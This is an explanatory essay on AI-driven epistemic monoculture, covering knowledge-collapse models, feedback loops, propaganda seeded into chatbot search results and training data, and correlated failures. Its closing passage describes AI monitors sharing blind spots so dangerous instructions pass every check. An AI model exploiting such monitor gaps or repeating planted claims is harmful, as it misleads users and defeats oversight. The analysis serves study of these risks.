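The distance is 0 if the two match and 1 if they have nothing in common. The table shows Peterson's results after nine generations. The last column gives the share of all knowledge that would have to vanish, with the rest keeping its correct proportions, to produce each distance.

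| Price of the AI method | Distance from the truth | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same as traditional research | 0.09 | 2% |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 | 9% |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 | 29% |

The study's best-known result, in the second row, is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. It comes from a simulation with chosen settings, which Peterson did not fit to data about any real society.

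One of those settings stops AI, by default, from reaching anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which excludes over 40% of the curve. When Peterson let it reach two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The greater variety of claims in newer models suggests that the default is too narrow for them. On the other hand, the 20% discount greatly understates how much cheaper a chatbot's answer is than a trip to an archive.

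How fast people learn also matters. If they quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, they return to traditional research, which can offset even a large discount on AI. The amount of knowledge in the tails matters less, unless AI is more than 30% cheaper.

The progressive decline also depends on the assumption that each new generation treats the knowledge it inherits as all there is to know. The news site The Decoder describes this as fixing an "epistemic horizon". Peterson found that knowledge keeps narrowing under this assumption, and that it hardly matters whether a new generation arrives every three rounds or every 20. The tails still shrink without the assumption, but the problem does not get worse over time. The assumption is plausible for a fact that no longer appears in textbooks or search results, but less so for one that a student could still find in a library catalogue.

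### When people stop contributing

In Peterson's simulation, the full range of knowledge is always available to anyone who makes the effort to find it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* drops this assumption. In its model, general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and only people's continuing efforts renew it.

In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, gives investing as an example. An investor needs to know how shares and bonds work and how much risk they can personally bear. People usually learn both at once, so when AI advice about the particular case gives them less reason to study, they also add less to general knowledge.

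If X is the precision of general knowledge, E is what people add in one period, and Σ² is how much the world changes, the next period's stock is:

X′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E))

With Σ² at 0.1 and E at 5, a knowledge stock of 5 stays constant. If AI permanently halves people's contributions to 2.5, the stock falls by roughly a fifth, to about 3.9, and then levels off rather than collapsing.

General knowledge collapses only if its decline also leads people to study less. They do so because knowing your own case is worth less when general knowledge is poor, and less study shrinks the stock of general knowledge further. In the model, this spiral can reduce the stock to zero only if effort has an elasticity above 4, meaning that a 10% fall in the reward for studying cuts study by more than a third. Even then, a well-informed society can sustain its knowledge until AI's accuracy passes a threshold,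 beyond which the stock falls to zero wherever it started.

An elasticity of 4 means that people react very strongly, and the model does not show that they do. Compulsory training, such as a medical degree, would make them react less. The basic version also assumes that AI discovers no general knowledge, although the paper mentions AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI generates some data of its own, some general knowledge remains even in the collapsed state.

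Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the people in the model come in identical cohorts that never overlap. A real society has members of different ages and interests, some of whom keep learning and teaching when others see no profit in it. Robbins argues that including such people would change the model's central results about stability.

The best-known evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there, but treats the evidence as partial and concludes that catastrophe is not guaranteed. The loss of knowledge may be smaller than the drop in posts, because some of the missing questions would have repeated old ones. The loss is greater if the missing posts are about new software, for which there are no earlier answers.

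In this model, more accurate AI can make people worse off even without a total collapse of knowledge, because better advice eventually fails to make up for poorer general knowledge. The Stone Center summary therefore proposes a temporary moratorium on AI agents if knowledge has fallen below the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. These measures are drastic, and the case for them depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. The model more firmly supports helping people share what they learn, which raises welfare whenever a society can sustain its knowledge at all.

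### One AI for everyone, or several local ones

AI can also distort shared knowledge even when people contribute as much as before. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one piece of evidence and repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. The fairest conclusion would weight everyone's evidence equally. An AI model learns from people's current beliefs and broadcasts a combined answer, which they include in their next average.

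Even without AI, a majority whose members mostly listen to each other has too much influence. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, and people are five times as likely to have a connection within their group as outside it, the majority supplies 67% of the evidence but has 76% of the influence on the final belief. An AI model trained on those beliefs can reinforce the imbalance. With groups of these sizes, a model that gives the majority more than 80% of the weight in training always makes the outcome worse.

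Giving the minority extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but can do harm at low or high ones. A developer who does not know how segregated the groups are therefore needs a weighting that works across a range of levels. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, for strongly segregated groups, practically no such weighting exists if the model updates too quickly. Slower updating helps because the model relies less on beliefs it has just influenced. Frequent retraining keeps a model current on the news but could make its account of public opinion less reliable.

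The theory also compares one general AI model with several local ones, each of which learns about a topic from the people who know it best. The local models improve knowledge of every topic compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one general model worsens knowledge of at least one topic. This result depends on the local models learning from the right people, which can be hard to arrange in practice.

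### The Lock-in Hypothesis

After the start, the people in that theory receive no evidence that could correct a shared mistake. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask when a group becomes so confident in a false belief that new evidence no longer helps. Their mathematical model has many users and one AI. Each user keeps collecting accurate but noisy evidence, which would eventually lead them to the truth if they worked alone. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to them. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their earlier views, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

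The outcome depends on a simple product:

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

If the product is above 1, the group never settles on the truth and becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, this happens once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, where 1 means trusting a source as much as oneself. With a billion users, almost any trust would seem enough, but Qiu and colleagues point out that an individual opinion counts for less in a larger group. The formula therefore shows how lock-in could arise, but it can't be used to calculate whether today's chatbots are past the threshold. It also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users.

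The researchers then simulated the process in natural language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether population decline is good for the young. The model also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and issued a summary. After 200 rounds, opinions on each topic had gathered near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, even where they had started evenly balanced.

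This is weak evidence about people because one language model played every character, the instructions specified how much the characters should trust the authority, and the characters received no new facts. Real users also hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots. But the result does show that a summary of everyone's views need not move a group towards the middle.

### Whether new versions of GPT narrowed what people wrote

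Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models on a free site. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from general subjects down to specific ideas. Two concepts count as very different if the smallest branch containing both is large. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

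The researchers expected users' messages to become less varied over time. This happened among people who used GPT-4, but the variety of concepts in messages rose among those who used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stronger result is that, on the main measure, the trend in diversity turned significantly downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A bend in the trend fits a feedback loop better than a sudden fall would, since a model presumably influences its users gradually. But the result for the last GPT-3.5 version was not significant on several other measures, and on one of them diversity seemed to rise.

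A change in who used the site could produce the same pattern without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 people write about religion and 50 about politics, and a new version attracts 50 more who write about politics. The effective number of topics, measured by the inverse Simpson index, falls from 2 to 1.8, even though the original users write the same things as before.

Qiu and colleagues tested this by comparing each of the most active 1% of users with themselves, adjusting for time, language and conversation length. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07). New users therefore cannot easily explain the whole pattern, but the evidence that individuals changed is much weaker than the evidence that the site as a whole did.

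Even this test does not rule out other explanations. The same person might ask GPT-3.5 about politics and GPT-4 about programming, then change that habit when one of them improves. GPT-4 was also missing from the data for four months. A new version may answer some requests better or refuse others, which would change what people ask without changing what they believe. Rival chatbots are a less likely cause, because their release dates did not match the switches.

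Most importantly, the test cannot show that learning from users caused the new versions to narrow people's messages, because those versions differed from the old ones in many ways at once. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies run randomised trials. A company could give some users a version trained on recent conversations and others an otherwise identical version without that training. If only the first group's messages became less varied, the loop through user data would be the likely cause.

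### Small biases that grow between people and AI

Laboratory experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, though in simpler tasks. In the first experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or happy. Exactly half the groups were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

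New participants then did the same task and were shown the classifier's answer in each trial. They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing any of the classifier's answers, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. They had learned the bias rather than copied the answers, because they judged each group of faces before seeing the classifier's answer for it.

When people took the classifier's place, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the AI but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. Being told that their partner was an AI explained part of the difference. When the researchers described the AI as a human, the rate of "sad" answers reached only 55% in the last block.

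The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If 53% of labels are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones, a program will be right most often by answering "sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot tested this with random labels, 53% of them "sad", the classifier answered "sad" every time. When they instead switched 3% of correct labels to "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. A shared slant in people's guesses may therefore grow most on subjects they know little about, because there is no consistent evidence to limit it.

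The effect also works in the other direction. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with a biased one made their estimates more biased, and they did not realise how much it had influenced them. In a third task, people became more likely to pick a white man as a probable financial manager after seeing pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that showed them as white men 85% of the time.

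These experiments show that a bias can pass from people to an AI and back in a stronger form. The faces experiment did not train a second classifier on the newly biased participants' judgments, so it cannot show how far the bias would grow over repeated rounds. Judging blurred impressions of faces is also unlike asking a chatbot about history, where a user can look up the answer.

### Splitting the data among many models

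Models might lose less knowledge if they learn from one another's text rather than only their own. Hodel and West tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. Each group started with 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text, divided equally among its members. After training, each model wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled each group's output, divided it among the members again, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

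They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The single model started best because it had learned from all the data, but its performance fell sharply as it trained on its own output. The 16 models had a sixteenth of the data each, so they started badly, but they improved over time. With OPT-125m, the main model tested, a single model had the best average perplexity over runs of up to three rounds. Four models were best over the full ten rounds, and the best number of models kept rising in runs of up to 20 rounds.

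Part of this advantage may not come from diversity. A model in a group of four trains on a quarter as much text in each round, which helps once the text has become poor. In a test that separates the two effects better, Hodel and West paired OPT-125m with GPT-2, a model from a different family, and gave both the same training data. The mixed pair consistently did better than two copies of either model, so a model seems to learn more from text that reflects strengths and mistakes different from its own.

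The results held up under somewhat more realistic conditions. Replacing 10% of the model text with original human text in every round slowed the decline, especially for the single model, but hardly changed the best number of models. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, the single model collapsed more severely, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to 16, the most the researchers tried.

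Even so, Hodel and West estimate that today's leading models have trillions of parameters and learn from about a million times as much data. The effect of a threefold increase in size is weak evidence for the effect of a ten-thousandfold one. The small models also had a much harder task than commercial ones in some respects. They continued the same Wikipedia passages in every round, and nobody checked their facts or added news. In the main experiments they also searched for the most probable text, although choosing words more randomly hardly changed which number of models was best. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how many distinct or accurate claims it makes. The experiments are good evidence that models learn poorly from their own output, but a regulator cannot use them to work out how many AI companies the world needs.

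Dividing existing text among companies would also leave every model with less knowledge at first. A company that wants the best product this year has no reason to accept that, even if all companies would gain later. Adding new sources avoids this problem. When Hodel and West gave two models different parts of the data, the pair did better from the start than two models trained on the same part. They suggest subsidies for specialised systems that use less common data or serve minority communities. A model trained on a regional archive that no other developer has used would add to the models' combined knowledge without taking data away from the others.

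## When uniformity becomes a safety risk

A shared source can do harm even if it is better than anything its users had before. The best-known argument for this is Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, in which two firms choose from the same applicants and each wants one employee. A firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

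Suppose two firms are hiring, and one applicant is outstanding while the rest are ordinary. A human evaluator spots her 70% of the time and the algorithm 85% of the time. When either misses her, it ranks her near the bottom. If both firms rely on their own evaluators, one of them hires her 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). If both use the algorithm, she gets a job only 85% of the time, because when it misses her, it misses her for both firms. Yet neither firm has a reason to return to its own evaluator, because if it alone switched, its chance of hiring her would fall from 42.5% to about 40%.

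Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such cases exist under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better, on average, than its runner-up. The other condition is that the second firm to hire must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in one standard model of ranking errors. In another, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and with some kinds of error a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its competitor.

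### How large the loss can be

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.551 under the shared algorithm and 0.552 with separate evaluators. In another example the loss was about 4%. They point out that such effects can persist at a low level and be hard to notice, because no sudden failure draws attention to them.

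Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their sources of advice freely, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. If the people already hired account for half the value of the best arrangement, the result follows at once. Otherwise, at least half of that value was still available when the firms made their choices, and some firms could have gained by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement.

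An outstanding applicant can be nearly twice as likely to be hired when only one firm uses a hiring algorithm as when every firm does. Suppose each of ten firms has a 0.1% chance of spotting her by itself, and the algorithm has a 1% chance. If all ten use the algorithm, the chance that somebody hires her is 1%. If one used it and nine relied on their own evaluators, the chance would be about 1.9%. But no firm gains by dropping the algorithm, because 1% shared among ten firms already gives each of them 0.1%.

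The guarantee depends on two assumptions that are less plausible outside hiring. The first is that no choice has a negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan allowed for bad hires who cost more than they produce, and found cases in which the best arrangement produces a gain but the shared algorithm produces a net loss. The second is that advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit to how badly advice can violate this assumption, there is no limit to the loss either. A false medical claim that most models repeat would break both assumptions, because patients who act on it may end up worse off than with no advice.

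### Exclusion, agency and information

The most common objection to a shared algorithm is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people remain without work however the firms rank them. When the firms share a ranking, the runner-up at one firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. With many algorithms, someone whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job.

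A shared algorithm might still exclude a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this is certain if every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, whereas a mixture of such algorithms might leave each group with some jobs. But if no algorithm is that biased, a single one cannot exclude an entire group, while a mixture still could. A single algorithm also makes discrimination easier to detect, because the outcome depends on one ranking rather than on how ninety rankings interact.

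Objections about people's control over their own prospects also apply to both uniformity and variety. When firms all use one algorithm, applicants share a single target and may learn to raise their scores without becoming better candidates. But when firms use different algorithms, an applicant can pick one firm and exploit the weaknesses of its system. Variety also rewards people who send out more applications, who tend to be wealthier.

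Hedden and Raghavan find objections about information more convincing. Firms that evaluate people separately collectively know more than one algorithm does, and they try more options. Suppose there is a 20% chance that unlucky early results lead a group to abandon the better of two treatments. If everyone follows the same pooled results, there is a 20% chance that nobody continues with the better treatment. If five groups work separately and their luck is independent, the chance that all five abandon it is about 0.03%. Hedden and Raghavan proved more generally that, over a long enough period, one shared pool of experience is more likely to miss the better option than several separate pools.

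Hedden and Raghavan's answer is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the estimates of many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged the firms' estimates selected the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and one ordinary shared algorithm did worse. An ensemble is still a monoculture, since everyone uses it, but it contains the information that variety would have provided. They doubt that it is always practical, because someone would first have to collect all the separate judgements, and avoiding that work is often the reason for using an algorithm.

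### Why hiring is a poor guide to knowledge

When firms rank candidates with the same algorithm, only one can hire the top candidate, so the others have to try people further down the list, including some the algorithm underrates. Beliefs don't have this limit, because a billion people can accept the same explanation of inflation without having to consider the second-best one.

Hedden and Raghavan draw this distinction themselves, saying that their theorem gives a strong reason to prefer variety where everyone can choose the same option. Their reply about exclusion also loses its force in such cases. Their example is film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor. Similarly, every assistant can recommend the same three solutions to homelessness and leave out a fourth. So the result, which looks reassuring for job applicants, is much less reassuring for ideas.

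Competition may restore some variety. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that award ceremonies would lose viewers if they all chose the same winners, and that drug companies would not all pursue the same compound, because only one can patent it. Journalists and novelists have a similar reason to avoid the obvious answer. But a patient who asks about a symptom wants a correct answer and gains nothing from an unusual one, so competition does less to protect variety where mistakes matter most.

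An ensemble for knowledge might be an assistant that consults several models and many sources before replying. This could help, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that adding models brings in less independent information than their number implies, and an ensemble can't supply knowledge that all its members lack. A single ensemble would also expose all its users to the same software fault. Its value depends heavily on whether it shows users when its sources disagree. If nine sources give one diagnosis and the tenth gives another, a doctor who sees only the majority answer misses a reason to order a test.

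### One false source, many models

When several AI models use the same website as a source, its false claims can reach people who have never heard of it. The most discussed example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, the audit covered 15 claims, and the chatbots debunked them in about 48% of answers and gave no answer in about 18%.

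An academic re-test later that year, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), obtained a much lower figure. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions several times, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. 8% cited the network's sites, and most of those treated the claims as unverified or disputed. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for including in its figure some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

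They also disagreed about the cause. NewsGuard blamed deliberate manipulation of AI, while the re-test attributed most of the problem to data voids, which are topics with little reliable information. The chatbots cited the network almost only when asked about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. If the network had broadly influenced the models, its claims should have appeared in answers to other questions too. The two explanations can overlap, because a propagandist can invent a story that nobody else has written about. Thirteen questions are too few to establish how often this happens.

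Later studies suggest that the choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a test in which five models gave nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions. Even when a question came directly from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the propaganda. The underlying paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), reports that such answers were particularly rare when questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. By contrast, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately examined poorly covered topics. In that study, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

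The danger therefore seems small for an average question and large for a few, but those few could still affect many people. If a billion people each asked one question a day, one question in 10,000 fell into such a gap, and models repeated a false claim in 70% of those cases, 70,000 people a day would receive one. Most of them would be asking about different obscure subjects. A planted claim would be more dangerous if its subject suddenly became important, for example during a disease outbreak, before reliable reporters had covered it.

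The main concern with monoculture is that the same false claim may reach several models, and there is some evidence that this happens. In the re-test, different chatbots supported the same false claims when asked the same questions, which led the researchers to doubt that the models had made them up. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also found that several chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources, to a degree that varied by topic. But the models do not all make the same errors. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them. Someone who compared the models' answers would have caught some of the errors.

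### Slants that enter through training

A web page that a model finds by search can lose its influence as soon as somebody corrects it or the search engine drops it, but the influence of text in the training data is harder to remove. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public corpus, matched text from Chinese state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese-language documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Text from coordinated sources can therefore make up much of the training data on a subject even when it is a small share of the whole corpus.

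The researchers then trained an open model on more of this material, and its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. They could not repeat that experiment with commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. In 75.3% of comparisons, people who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

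These comparisons are correlational, so a model could have learned to praise a censored country's leaders from ordinary writers there instead of from state media. But the training experiment shows that the proposed mechanism works. The problem may be persisting. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports in *state media llm* that current models complete phrases from state media more often than the models in the original study did, though larger models may memorise more of their training data in general.

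Developers can remove such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose makers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. They argue that this text reflects one permitted view, regardless of what Russians think, because of laws against dissent. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites that developers could exclude. If every developer used the same list, one correction would protect every model, but a site listed by mistake would be missing from every model's training data. The list would therefore need outside review and a way to appeal.

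### Whether different problem-solvers do better

The broader argument for variety is that a group whose members think differently can solve problems that a group of similar experts cannot. Its best-known mathematical support is a theorem by Hong and Page, published in 2004 in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, people improve a solution step by step until they get stuck. Nobody always finds the best solution, but for every inferior one, somebody in the population can find an improvement. If the population is large enough, a large random group drawn from it will then almost certainly outperform an equally large group of its best individuals.

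Suppose the best solver gets stuck on 10% of problems. Ten people who think exactly like her also get stuck on that same 10%. Ten weaker solvers might each get stuck on 30%, but if their failures are independent, all ten get stuck on only about 0.0006% of problems.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that a large enough random group contains whoever is needed at each step, and that the group of top performers consists of copies of one person. The theorem therefore compares a team that has every necessary skill with a team of identical members, which nobody would recruit in practice. In later simulations, Grim and colleagues (2019) found that experts regain the advantage when problems have a more regular structure, so that skill on one problem carries over to the next.

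Thompson's objection is convincing as a criticism of claims about human committees. It is weaker for AI, because companies do run many copies of their best model and have them check one another, so that half of the comparison is realistic. The other half is still doubtful. The theorem assumes that for every bad answer, somebody can improve it, but current models all fail on some of the same problems. Replacing ten copies of one model with ten different models would not necessarily supply the missing skill.

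When all the models share data with the same gap, Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case only more independent data can reduce the risk. The amount needed is moderate. A random sample of about 4,600 people has a 1% chance of missing a group that makes up one person in 1,000, and a sample of about 6,900 has a 0.1% chance. Each further tenfold reduction requires about 2,300 more people. The calculation assumes a random sample, so it doesn't apply to groups whose knowledge never reaches the web.

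### When slower agreement protects the truth

Variety can also be useful temporarily, while the evidence is still unclear. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) simulates scientists who choose between two methods, test whichever seems better, and share the results with colleagues. When everyone sees everyone's results, the community agrees sooner but settles on the worse method more often, because a few misleading results can persuade all of them to stop testing the better one. When scientists have fewer connections, some of them keep testing the better one long enough to discover the mistake.

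Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the bacterium responsible. If one or two more laboratories had ignored the consensus, doctors might have begun curing ulcers with antibiotics decades earlier.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that the effect appears mainly when there are few scientists, each collects little data, and the two methods are nearly equal. On easier questions, sharing everything is faster and just as reliable. Delay also harms patients, who continue to receive the worse treatment while researchers disagree. Zollman's result therefore supports protecting dissent on difficult open questions, but not making assistants disagree about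 settled ones, such as whether smoking causes cancer.

An assistant that answers questions about a new treatment can have the same effect as the fully connected community. If it gives every doctor the same reading of three early trials, fewer doctors may try the alternative. This would depend on how the assistant presents the evidence. Mentioning that the trials were small and describing the competing explanation preserves more useful disagreement than only naming the leading treatment.

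### Banks and funds that act together

Financial regulators were worried about uniform behaviour long before AI researchers were. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that common AI models and data sources could make firms trade, lend and set prices more alike, which could worsen a market crisis. It separately warned about firms' dependence on a few technology suppliers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too much to the same borrowers.

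Uniformity becomes dangerous when it makes many institutions act at the same time. Suppose ten large funds own the same shares, and each fund's model triggers a sale on 1% of trading days. If the models are independent, five or more funds will sell on the same day about once in 165,000 years. If all ten funds use the same model, they will all sell together two or three times a year. Each fund sells equally often in both cases, but a market that can absorb one seller may not have enough buyers for ten, and the fall in price can force other investors to sell.

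Even without AI, real funds are never independent, since they all read the same news and tend to panic together. A good reply to the regulators is that AI could reduce the herding that comes from investors copying each other. In a 2025 laboratory study, Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve found that AI models playing traders relied more on their own information than people did and followed the crowd less. But AI would not prevent herding when investors independently receive the same advice, and the experiment does not show how much firms' real systems have in common. The Financial Stability Board itself said that regulators lack good data on this.

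### How official bodies and developers classify the risk

Official lists of AI risks mostly mention uniformity in connection with other risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of some 30 countries, treated market concentration and single points of failure as a risk in its first full edition, in 2025, because a flaw in one dominant system could affect many organisations at once. The 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate category for epistemic monoculture. Its main systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy, including the loss of critical thinking through reliance on AI.

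The US standards agency NIST lists "harmful bias and homogenization" as one of twelve risks in its 2024 guide to generative AI. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread at scale, and an error shared by many models could do that. But the accompanying code of practice requires the leading developers to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation might cover a planted falsehood, but it would not cover an innocent mistake that every model makes.

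Among developers, Anthropic has addressed the subject most directly. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the company notes that all copies of a model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up. It asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and to avoid making people's views more uniform. This is guidance for Claude's judgement, unlike the constitution's absolute prohibitions on such things as helping to build biological weapons. OpenAI's framework for severe risks concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

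Under such frameworks, developers usually test one model at a time, which is a poor way to find this kind of risk. Burtch points out that a coding assistant's suggestion can be correct, secure and legal, and still create a risk when thousands of projects adopt it. The assistant's developer could examine every answer and find nothing wrong. Only a regulator or researcher who compares many users and companies would see how much depends on the same suggestion. Developers' risk frameworks leave out monoculture, but this is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

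### What would make uniformity a safety matter

Uniformity becomes a safety risk when it raises the chance of serious harm that ordinary safeguards would otherwise have limited. A million wedding speeches with the same joke are a cultural loss, but not a safety risk. Four features make uniformity more likely to become a safety risk: scale, simultaneity, difficulty of detection and difficulty of reversal.

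Wide use alone does not make uniform advice a safety risk. If a widely used model gives slightly bad advice about removing stains, it may ruin many shirts, but the total is still only a sum of small harms. Uniform advice can also reduce harm at scale. If every assistant recommends calling an ambulance for chest pain, that consistency saves lives, and a patient in a village gets the same advice as one in a capital city.

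Failures sometimes do more damage when they happen at the same time than when they are spread out. If one hospital's diagnostic system fails, neighbouring hospitals can take its patients, but if they all use the same system, there may be nowhere to send them. A second opinion likewise provides no protection if it fails whenever the first one does. In a less dramatic example from the 2026 US election, Greene and Shapiro report that every major commercial model they tested answered questions about voting much worse in Spanish than in English, so a Spanish-speaking voter could not have avoided the problem by switching models.

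Correlated errors can be harder to detect than the single point of failure Burtch distinguishes them from. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, an example of a single point of failure, crashed millions of computers, and the problem was widely known within hours. A correlated error can leave every system running normally. When several models confidently give the same wrong answer, users have less reason to investigate than if the models had crashed or disagreed. But uniformity can help those who do investigate, because a researcher who finds an error in one widely used model has found it for all its users.

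How easily an error can be reversed depends on where it is. A developer can correct a widely used hosted model for everyone at once, but the update does not change what people already believe, the pages they have written or the decisions they have made. If later models are trained on those pages, the error could become locked in. A model whose weights anyone can download is harder to correct, because its developer cannot update other people's copies.

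The table gives a rough assessment of several cases by these criteria.

| Case | Do failures coincide? | Is the error hard to detect? | Is it hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most models compare time to a river | Yes, but without serious harm | No | No |
| Several models find one planted claim by search | Yes, on the same question | Sometimes, on obscure topics | Usually not |
| Several models learn a political slant from the same text | Yes, in the same language | Yes | Yes, since it may require retraining |
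| Many funds act on the same trading model | Yes, with losses that feed on each other | Yes, until the market falls | Yes, because the losses are real |
| A model checks another that has the same blind spot | Yes, on the same items | Yes, without outside evidence | It depends on what people did with the answer |

The last case has the strongest claim to be a safety problem, and it doesn't depend on people's beliefs changing gradually. Companies already use AI to check code, grade other models' answers and monitor AI agents. If these systems share a blind spot, a dangerous instruction or a serious software flaw could get through every check, and each check would still be recorded as passed.
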